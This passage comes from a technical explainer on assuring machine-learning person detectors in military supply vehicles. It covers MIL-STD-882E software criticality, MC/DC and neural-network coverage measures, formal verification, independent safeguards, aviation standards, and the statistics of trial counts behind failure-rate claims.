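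| 2, semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene | A separate system has time to stop the vehicle |
| 3, redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something else must complete, with redundant independent safeguards for each hazard | The vehicle drives on only if independent obstacle sensors also report a clear path |
| 4, influential | Informs an operator, who does not need to act on the information to avoid an accident | It marks people on a map for a driver who is watching the road |
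| 5, no safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | It counts pedestrians in recordings after the trip |

Together, severity and control category determine the software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
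| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programmes guidance on carrying out these tasks.

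A vehicle that hits someone at 6 metres per second can kill them, so the detector belongs in the catastrophic column. If its detections alone trigger the brakes, it is in category 1 and has an index of 1. A remote supervisor with a stop button might move it to category 2, provided the supervisor has time to react. If a person comes into view 20 metres ahead and the vehicle needs 7.5 metres to stop, the supervisor has 12.5 metres, or about 2.1 seconds, in which to react. Even if the supervisor can react that fast, the index is still 1. The index changes to 2, and code analysis is no longer required, only if the design reaches category 3.

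If a programme leaves some of the tasks undone, it must record the software's contribution to system risk as high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 or low at index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The standard therefore allows a component that nobody can analyse, provided an official accepts the resulting risk.

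### MC/DC on a three-condition decision

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is an established technique for examining code. A decision is a true-or-false expression that determines what the program does next. Its conditions are the individual true-or-false statements within it. A set of tests achieves MC/DC if it shows, for every condition, that changing that condition alone can change the decision's outcome.

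Suppose the braking function also has to brake for people who are about to step into the vehicle's path. The rule is:

brake = A and (B or C)

A means that the detection scores at least 0.50, B that the person is in the path, and C that the person is moving towards it. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | A: score at least 0.50 | B: in the path | C: moving towards the path | Correct outcome |
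|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | do not brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | do not brake |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition independently affects it. For a decision with n independent conditions, the technique needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing all combinations needs 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, 11 tests can be enough instead of 1,024.

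Suppose the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", so the vehicle brakes only if all three conditions are true. Two tests, one with all three true and one with all three false, would produce both outcomes, braking and not braking, and miss the mistake. Test 1 reveals it, because the vehicle fails to brake for a person in its path.

MC/DC cannot reveal a condition that the programmer forgot. If the code contains only A and B, tests 1 to 3 achieve full coverage even though C is missing. Engineers therefore derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage to check those tests. If the tests leave a condition unexercised, either the engineers have overlooked a case or the code does something that no requirement explains. This check is valuable for hand-written software because the conditions in the code contain the programmer's logic.

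### Full coverage of a network's code

The program that runs the detector calculates a weighted sum for every unit. Apart from the loops that repeat this calculation, the program's only decision is whether the sum is positive, and that decision has a single condition. One image normally produces positive sums in some units and not in others, so it can be enough to achieve full MC/DC for the whole program. Some versions set negative sums to zero with a single processor instruction, so they don't contain this decision.

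An untrained detector with random weights runs the same program as a trained one and achieves the same coverage, though it cannot recognise anybody. Retraining can change which people the detector finds without changing a line of code. MC/DC does not cover the weights, which determine the detector's behaviour.

Engineers could instead treat every unit as a condition that is true when its sum is positive. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and image detectors are far larger. Even testing every combination would not be enough, because two images with the same combination can lead to opposite decisions about braking. While each unit stays on the same side of zero, the layers together compute one weighted sum of the pixel values, and changes in those values can still move the score from 0.49 to 0.51.

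*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper by US Navy engineers, examines the consequences for the level of rigour. The engineers designed a fictional programme in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. Learned functions plan the route, control the robots' walking and recognise the recipient, and a delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident.

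The first part of the safety process worked as usual, since severity, control category and criticality index are the same whether a function is learned or hand-written. But at index 1, which applies to a catastrophic hazard under autonomous or semi-autonomous control, the programme has to carry out code-level analysis, such as MC/DC or an equivalent. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that it would "likely be impossible" to complete all the tasks for a learned function. Testing every input instead would take too much computing time, even for small systems. If each of the 921,600 colour values in the vehicle's camera image has 256 levels, there are 256⁹²¹⁶⁰⁰ possible images.

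This is an expert judgement from a design exercise, and the team was still building its example system. The judgement is convincing if the task is meant to help people understand what the function will do. But a defence programme that took the task literally could run MC/DC on the detector's short source code, report 100% coverage and record the work as complete. This would be more dangerous than admitting the gap, because it would remove the high-risk entry that calls for an official's decision.

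### Coverage measures for neural networks

Since 2017, researchers have tried to define a form of coverage that suits neural networks. The original measure, neuron coverage, counts the units that respond strongly to at least one test input:

neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input ÷ all units

Suppose a network has 1,000 units. The first image activates 400 of them, and the second activates 350, of which 150 are new. The two images together give a neuron coverage of 55%.

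Later measures are more demanding. One divides the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another checks for outputs outside that range, on the theory that unusual activity may accompany unusual behaviour.

Sign-sign coverage adapts MC/DC by treating a unit in one layer as a condition and a unit in the next layer that receives its output as a decision. For every such pair, the tester needs two inputs. Between one input and the other, both units must switch between positive and non-positive, while every other unit in the first unit's layer stays on the same side of zero. Three related measures use a sufficiently large change in value in place of one or both switches.

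High coverage does not show that a model is safe. A test set can activate every unit of a network that performs badly, because coverage measures how much of the network the tests exercise, not how accurate the network is. Once coverage has reached 100%, testers also cannot use it to decide which further images to add.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which higher coverage did not always go with a better model. It also cites an experiment by Harel and colleagues showing that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural inputs and even correlate negatively with fault detection. A team that chose tests to maximise neuron coverage could therefore find fewer faults.

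Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced in 2023, does not use thresholds. It measures how much the outputs of the units in each layer vary, and how much they vary together, then adds the results across all layers. Its developers set out eight requirements for a good coverage measure, and NLC was the only measure to meet them all. Kim and colleagues, however, argue that it lacks the basic properties of a coverage measure.

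The first problem is that NLC can fall when testers add tests. Suppose a unit outputs +10 and −10 for two inputs. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two inputs that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

To fix this, the developers counted an input only if it raises the total. The result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the final variance is 100 if the inputs with ±10 come first and 62.5 if those with ±5 do. Kim and colleagues ran the same image sets in 20 random orders and found gaps of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest totals. NLC also has no upper limit, so a test team cannot use its value to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case they examined.

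They also dispute the assumption that a test set with greater coverage must be better at finding faults. A set of rare, difficult cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary situations untested. In one experiment, they created 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image model. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. A set with small adversarial changes that had not altered the original model's answers exposed 46, though NLC's developers had treated such inputs as weak tests. The difference is too small to show that the altered set is better, but it undermines a fixed ranking that puts the ordinary set first.

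All these measures were first used on image networks or other simple networks. In *Antidote or Placebo*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven of them to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. For the classification tasks, they took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered sets. In the first, small changes such as "How" to "Htow" left the model's answer unchanged. In the second, changes such as "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong. A measure that helps testers find errors should increase clearly more for the second set than for the first.

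The erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. For example, in models of the same type as BERT, an early language model from Google, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 0.024 with the noisy texts and by 0.026 with the erroneous ones. Repeated sampling indicated that this small difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not help find errors in practice. At lower thresholds, BERT's coverage was already at or near 100% before the altered texts were added, so it could hardly rise.

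The coverage measures were better at comparing the variety of test sets. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with sets made of slightly altered copies of a much smaller sample. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order of diversity in 26 of 33 classification cases, and correctly indicated which set had the better balance of categories in 30 of 33 cases. Using coverage to guide how new tests were created increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%.

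The critique of NLC casts some doubt on the diversity result because it disputes the same method of ranking test sets. When Kim and colleagues made noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images, the copies produced network activity similar to that from the full test set. Activity from copies of 100 similar images differed from that of the full set by nearly 200 times as much. A small, well-chosen sample can therefore be quite diverse, so the expected order may have been wrong in some of the 33 cases.

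A test team could still use these measures to choose between two test sets of the same size, or to notice that a large set consists mainly of near-copies. For images, the diversity of the pictures themselves has been a better guide to faults than neuron coverage. To measure neuron coverage, the team also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a supplier may not provide. No result so far justifies a contract clause that accepts a detector once its tests reach, say, 95% neuron coverage.

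### Rigour tasks written for learned components

The Navy's work led to a set of tasks for AI that could replace conventional code analysis. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) lists fourteen tasks across requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence the programme needs in the function. Each task consists of questions or points for the developers to consider.

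In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022) would first have developers explain why conventional software cannot do the job and why the learned component needs its proposed degree of autonomy. If few checks on the component's decisions are possible, developers would have to describe its weaknesses, where its training data came from and whether an outside body will review the datasets. These questions are useful early on because the programme can still choose a simpler design.

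Other questions concern the detector's connections to the rest of the system. Nagy and Sivapragasam list six about corrupted inputs. For example, if the camera driver on the supply vehicle might swap red and blue, the developers have to say whether the detector needs extra training for this fault, whether they can obtain enough suitable images, and whether those images would represent the fault accurately. Measuring MC/DC on the detector's program would not lead developers to any of these questions.

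Most of the questions have no standard for a passing answer. To show that the training data represent operational conditions, one developer may count the images for every posture, light level and type of terrain, while another may write only a paragraph of reassurance. The questions also rely on reviewers to think of the conditions that matter. If nobody thinks of soldiers lying in tall grass, a developer can answer every question honestly and still deliver a detector that misses them.

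A list of objectives can be more concrete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems. One of them is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." For the supply vehicle, the developers could support this objective by covering the camera lens with mud and showing that the vehicle stops or slows down. The SCSC-153B version of the list also gives information on which techniques to use at different levels of criticality, much as MIL-STD-882E ties its tasks to the index. Reviewers can use such a list to see what evidence to expect, but somebody still has to decide how many tests with a muddy lens, and how many successful stops, are enough.

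### Proofs for small networks

Formal verification offers stronger evidence than a completed questionnaire. It proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including untested ones. For example, some developers calculate certified bounds against adversarial changes.

A network with two inputs shows how a proof works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and let the output be:

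y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the engineer has to prove that y never exceeds 1. Neither unit can exceed 1, so their sum cannot exceed 2, but this bound is too loose. The engineer therefore considers two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit gives zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit gives zero and the same argument applies. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, which completes the proof.

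Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so verification programs have to rule out large groups at once. In 2017, researchers used a program called Reluplex to check 300-unit networks developed for an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. The networks had only five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could state in numbers what advice would be wrong in a given situation.

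A similar proof could be worthwhile for a small learned controller that sets the supply vehicle's brake pressure from speed and distance. The engineers might require full pressure whenever the vehicle is moving at 6 metres per second and a person is within 7.5 metres. The program would then either prove that the controller always complies or find a speed and distance at which it does not. The engineers would have to repeat the proof whenever they retrained the controller.

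The detector is a much harder case, partly because of its size and partly because nobody can write a formula that separates images containing a person from all others. The engineers therefore cannot state the property they most want to prove. Certified bounds are still possible, but they hold only for particular images. Even a proof for the controller is useful only if the distance it receives is right.

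### Lowering the control category

Nagy and Sivapragasam consider reducing the safety significance of the AI the most effective way to increase confidence until better analysis techniques exist. The programme can do this by making the possible accident less severe or by giving the software less control. For a catastrophic hazard, they consider category 3 the lowest attainable if the software controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information.

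On the supply vehicle, the designers could add two independent laser sensors and a short hand-written program that stops the vehicle for any solid object in its path. The vehicle would drive on only if both the detector and the sensors reported a clear path. The detector could then move to category 3, which lowers its index to 2 and removes the requirement for code analysis. Stopping for people would then also depend on the hand-written program, which engineers can examine with MC/DC.

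This arrangement is useful because the safeguard can stop the vehicle when the detector fails, whatever the reason for the failure. But it also limits performance. Suppose the laser sensors can reliably pick out a soldier lying down only within 4 metres. The vehicle must then be able to stop within that distance. With the same half-second delay and the same braking, its highest safe speed v satisfies:

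0.5v + v² ÷ (2 × 4) = 4

The solution is v = 4 metres per second, or about 14 kilometres an hour instead of 22. The sensors would also stop the vehicle for tall grass. If the designers make the sensors less sensitive to avoid this, the sensors may also miss the soldier. If a simple safeguard could always tell a soldier from grass, there would be little need for a learned detector.

The lower category is justified only if the safeguard is independent. Dust may blind the camera and the lasers together, and the failure of a shared computer or power supply could disable both. A remote supervisor is independent of the sensors, but may not notice the danger within two seconds. Index 2 still requires an analysis of the detector's design. The Navy team listed as an open question what such an analysis would mean for a network that even its developers only partly understand.

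*Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026), a talk announced for April 2026, outlines a framework in which assurance requirements become stricter as people have less direct control. The framework also includes watchdogs, which monitor a system for faults, and fault-tolerant operation.

### The unfinished revision of MIL-STD-882E

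The Department of Defense has recognised since at least 2021 that its standard lacks guidance on AI. In January 2021, an Air Force command drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F. According to Green, the draft's cover letter said that software hazard analysis had for years assumed that software was deterministic, and called the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft included some AI safety tasks for contractors, but a separate criticality matrix and index for AI were still under development.

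The department did not publish this draft as the new standard. It set up a joint working group in 2021 to decide whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, replace parts of it with references to civilian standards, or cancel it and use a civilian standard instead. By October 2024, technical specialists had identified 62 gaps in the standard and the group had scheduled six meetings to review them (DeLuca and Vega, *MIL-STD-882E*, 2024). If the department decided to keep the standard, the Air Force would publish MIL-STD-882F in increments and then decide what a later version, 882G, would contain.

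The only update published in the meantime is Change 1, which was part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), dates the change to 27 September 2023 and lists it as the current version. In a presentation the following month, Green stated that the standard still contained no guidance on AI. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to MIL-STD-882E in a safety supplement issued on 1 May 2026.

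Safety engineers can learn about methods that the standard does not yet contain. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) outlines a course that draws on separate guidance for machine learning. The course covers a criticality index for AI functions and the evidence engineers need to show that they have completed AI rigour tasks. A programme that wants its contractor to use these methods has to specify them in the contract.

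### Civil aviation

Civil aviation regulators face the same problem with code coverage. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers have to achieve MC/DC for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Software with less serious failure consequences needs only simpler coverage, such as running every statement at least once. As with MIL-STD-882E, a learned component's code could meet the coverage requirement without anyone examining its weights.

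The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper focuses on how the data are chosen and prepared, how the model is trained, and evidence that the trained model performs adequately on new inputs. It also classifies applications by the human's role, from systems that assist a person to those that act more autonomously. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

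SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint process standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for aircraft products that contain machine learning. Their work and EASA's specify evidence about data and training where code coverage reveals little, which addresses the gap that the Navy engineers found. A US defence programme could adopt parts of either approach by contract without waiting for MIL-STD-882F, but it would still have to set its own acceptance thresholds for military conditions, such as soldiers in camouflage or an enemy trying to deceive the detector.

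## How many trials a failure-rate claim needs

Analysing the code reveals almost nothing about how often the supply vehicle's detector will miss a person, so the programme has to estimate this from trials. The lower the failure rate officials will accept, the more trials they need. Many safety requirements would need more trials than any test range can run.

### Trials without a failure

If each trial is an encounter with a person in the vehicle's path, and the vehicle fails each trial independently with the same probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A vehicle that fails 10% of the time would pass 50 in a row only about 0.5% of the time, so 50 clean trials are good evidence against a failure probability of 10%. They are weak evidence against 2%, because a vehicle that fails 2% of the time would pass all 50 about 36% of the time.

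To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is no higher than p, the tester needs enough trials that a worse vehicle would pass them all at most 1 − C of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
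|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3 ÷ p trials without a failure when p is small. Fifty such trials support a claim that the rate is below about 5.8%. In AAA's track tests of passenger cars, the Toyota Camry avoided a dummy in standard clothes in all five night runs, which supports only a claim that its failure rate under those conditions is below about 45%.

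Showing that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials if there are no failures, and about 4,740 if there is one. A test that allows no failures also rejects many good vehicles. A vehicle with a true failure probability of one in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A formula given by Wiesbrock gives the number of trials needed to limit the risks of both wrongly rejecting a vehicle and wrongly accepting one. If the true probability is about half the permitted one in 1,000, limiting each risk to 5% takes about 31,500 trials.

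Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence, in the classical sense, means that an unacceptable system would have passed the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% probability of being acceptable. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to be acceptable before testing.

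### A limit on all software

Suppose an army has 100 supply vehicles that together encounter 100,000 people in their path each year. A failure probability of one in 1,000 would mean about 100 collisions a year. To have only about one collision in ten years, the army needs a failure probability of one in a million, and showing that takes about three million trials without a collision. At five minutes per trial, this would take more than 28 years on a single track running day and night.

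This problem is older than modern machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait about 114 years.

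The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the limit. One possibility is to predict the final failure rate from how the rate falls as developers repair the faults they find. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

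Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers would need as much testing to confirm that rate as they would for a single program. When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same objection applies to any claim that the supply vehicle's detector and laser sensors fail independently.

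Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the failure rate itself as uncertain. If an observer has no earlier evidence and a program runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore expect only a 50% chance of another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini also analysed failures from tests of a command and control system. Nearly twelve times as much testing and repair increased the estimated mean time to the next failure less than fourfold, because testers first found and removed the faults that caused failures most often.

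Both papers are about conventional software, so the limit is not unique to neural networks. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, recommends probabilistic testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. The reliability testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can do.

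### Other evidence for conventional software

Engineers can often supplement trials of conventional software. Some programs have so few possible inputs that a computer can test them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test environment at Dstl, the British defence research laboratory, that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million. At that speed, 32 cores could test them all in under four hours. A formal specification supplied the correct outputs automatically, whereas a person has to label each new image for the vehicle's detector.

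A short program may also contain no faults. Reviewers who have read the code and checked proofs about it can be fairly confident of this, and tests without failures increase their confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, apply this reasoning to simple shutdown systems for nuclear reactors. They don't extend it to autonomous vehicles, because software that relies on machine learning for a complex driving task cannot be expected to be faultless.

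The vehicle's detector has too many possible inputs to test them all and no readable rules to review, so trials have to supply much more of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues likewise argue that machine learning in general rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operational testing more important.

### Ten thousand frames from twenty runs

Images are much cheaper than track trials, but consecutive frames are not independent because they usually show the same person in the same clothes and light. A camera that records 10 frames a second collects 10,000 frames in under 17 minutes. If the detector makes no mistakes on them, applying the formula for independent trials would wrongly support a claim that the error probability is at most 0.03% per frame.

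Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If the frames come in groups of m, and the results of two frames in the same group have an average correlation of ρ, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of frames ÷ design effect

Suppose the 10,000 frames come from 20 runs of 500 frames, with a correlation of 0.1 within each run. The design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.1 = 50.9, so the frames contain about as much information as 196 independent ones. If there are no errors, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent frames. The 1.5% is approximate because the design effect describes the uncertainty of an average, not of a zero-failure result.

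| Runs | Frames per run | Total frames | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 198 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 393 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 5,263 |

Doubling the number of runs doubles the effective sample, but making each run twice as long barely increases it. A test team that can afford to label 10,000 frames should therefore take a few from each of many runs. The calculation still does not account for how much runs on the same track with the same dummy have in common.

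The team also needs an estimate of ρ. If the detector made no errors, the results can't show how errors cluster, so the team has to use a value from an earlier version or a similar detector. If there were errors, the team can resample whole runs instead of estimating ρ. A computer draws 20 runs at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, calculates the error rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of these rates shows the uncertainty. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses this method with 76 source tasks and 5,000 repetitions, keeping all the cases derived from one task together.

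### From frames to missions

A commander wants to know how often a mission will fail, not how often a frame will. If each frame has an error probability p, the camera records K frames an hour, and the mission lasts t hours, the probability of at least one error is:

mission error probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

At 10 frames a second, a one-hour mission has 36,000 frames. If the probability of an error is one in a million per frame, the chance of at least one error during the mission is 3.5%. At one in 10,000 per frame, it is 97%. To keep the chance per mission at one in 1,000, the detector can make an error on only about one frame in 36 million.

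Butler and Finelli, who use this formula, state that p must be constant over time. The frames must also be independent. If both assumptions hold, counting frames instead of missions does not reduce the driving required. Showing an error rate of at most one in 36 million frames at 95% confidence takes about 108 million error-free frames. The camera records that many in 2,995 one-hour missions, the same number that the formula for whole missions gives.

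When the assumptions fail, the estimated failure rate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a person comes into view 20 metres ahead of a vehicle, which must detect them before it is 7.5 metres away. At 6 metres per second, the camera takes about 20 frames over that distance. If the detector had a 10% chance of missing the person in each frame, independently of the others, it would miss them in all 20 with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if one person in 100 is lying in a position that the detector never recognises, that probability is at least 10⁻². The best unit for a failure-rate claim is therefore a whole encounter or mission.

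### The operational profile

Even many independent trials give the failure rate only for the conditions in which they took place. The operational profile describes how often each kind of situation will occur in service. Salako and Zhao require testers to draw test cases according to this profile, so that each case is as likely in testing as in real operation.

A failure rate depends on the mix of test cases, just as accuracy and recall do. Suppose the vehicle misses more people at night than by day. If 90% of the trials take place by day but only half of the encounters in service do, the trials will understate the miss rate in service. More trials with the same mix would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

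Tests designed to find faults deliberately depart from the profile of expected use. A tester who tries every combination of light, distance and clothing equally often will find more weaknesses than one who copies an ordinary week of convoys. But the first tester can't read a failure rate directly from the results, so a programme needs both kinds of test or a way to weight the results.

An army can estimate the profile from old convoy logs, planned routes and interviews with drivers. Ashmore suggests using several possible profiles, which is practical for software that can run millions of tests automatically but may multiply the cost of track trials. Military profiles are unusually uncertain, because the next operation may take place in another climate, and an enemy who discovers that the vehicle's vision is poor at night can attack after dark.

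Defence programmes often have small samples and tight budgets, so Seif and colleagues propose combining evidence from contractor, developmental and operational tests, which makes better use of the available data. But an analyst who combines 1,000 developmental trials in daylight with 50 operational trials at night can't treat them as 1,050 equivalent trials, and needs a model of how the two sets of conditions are related.

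### Adding prior evidence

Bayesian methods can combine trials with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each range of possible failure rates, and updates it after the trials. When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can be dangerously optimistic.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. The assessor might state only that there is an 80% probability that the vehicle fails in at most one encounter in 10,000. Of all the priors that agree with this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. For n trials without a failure, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove reduces to:

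c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε, and c is the confidence after the trials that it is below p. With ε at one in 10,000 and p at one in 1,000, reaching 95% takes:

| Prior confidence θ | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 20% | 4,810 |

Strong prior evidence reduces the number of trials needed by more than 1,200 from the classical 2,995. An assessor who is only 50% confident beforehand needs more than 2,995, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

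It is hard to justify 80% for a detector that nobody can inspect. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning. On the supply vehicle, one such subsystem could be the hand-written program that stops for solid objects, if the laser sensors can detect a person lying down. The trials then support a claim about the whole vehicle but provide little evidence about the detector. Assessors also tend to overrate their evidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, told a workshop that expensive analyses supporting claims of very low accident probabilities are "so often wrong".

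The choice of prior can change the number of trials tenfold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor treats every failure probability as equally likely before testing, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor specifies only two points of that prior and assumes the worst elsewhere, the number rises to 46,861.

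Salako and Zhao extended the method to trials that may be correlated. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident before testing that a program fails on at most one demand in 100,000, but thinks failures may cluster. As tests without failure accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the program fails on at most one demand in 10,000 first rises and then falls. A very long record without failures can also occur because the tests were too easy or the oracle missed failures. In their autonomous-vehicle example, a few failures among many successful miles could eventually justify more confidence than a perfect record.

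A programme can also collect part of the evidence in service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a method developed by Bishop and colleagues. With this method, the army might start with five vehicles on one route and add more only when their failure-free record supports a low probability of failure over the next period. This limits the early risk but does not remove it, because soldiers and civilians near the first vehicles are exposed before the evidence exists.

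### Testing rare conditions more often

Stratified sampling divides the encounters into groups, tests each group separately, and weights the results by how common each group is in service. Suppose people lying down make up 1% of encounters. The detector misses 30% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, so its overall miss rate is about 0.4%. A random sample of 1,000 encounters would contain only about ten people lying down. The tester could instead run 500 trials with people lying down and 500 with others, then calculate:

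overall miss rate = 0.01 × rate for people lying down + 0.99 × rate for others

In this example, the estimate has about half the variance of one from a random sample of the same size, the same reduction as doubling the number of random trials. The tester also learns much more about the dangerous group. But the weights have to be right. If people lying down make up 5% of encounters, the true miss rate is about 1.6%, four times the estimate. The common encounters also still need many trials. If the detector missed none of the 500 other people, the test would
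 only support an upper limit of 0.6% on the miss rate for that group.

Importance sampling uses the same idea with a weight for each trial, equal to the probability of its conditions in service divided by their probability in the test. Wiesbrock proposes weighting existing test results in this way. If 950 of 1,000 old trials took place by day and 50 at night, but service is evenly divided, each day trial gets a weight of 0.53 and each night trial a weight of 10. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

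(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights ≈ 190

The 1,000 trials therefore give about as much information as 190 trials run in the new mix of conditions, because half of the failure-rate estimate depends on the 50 night trials. If the old tests had included no night trials, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

### Choosing which field images to label

An army may have plenty of images from the field but lack the resources to label them all. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to choose a small set that still gives a good estimate of a model's accuracy. The method takes each unit in the network's last hidden layer, the one just before its answer, and divides the unit's range of outputs into sections. An algorithm then selects images whose distribution over these sections resembles that of the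 whole collection. In experiments with several networks and datasets, the method needed only about half as many labels as random selection for the same precision.

A simpler method groups images by the model's confidence in its answers. Li and colleagues found that this worked very well when the model suited the field data. When it did not, which is the situation that worries testers most, the confidence scores were unreliable, so the method worked poorly.

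Like neuron coverage, selection with the last hidden layer requires access to the model's internal activity. It reduces only labelling, and the army still has to collect images that represent its operations. Halving three million labels would still leave 1.5 million. The experiments also measured average accuracy, not the probability of very rare failures.

### Operating conditions as probability distributions

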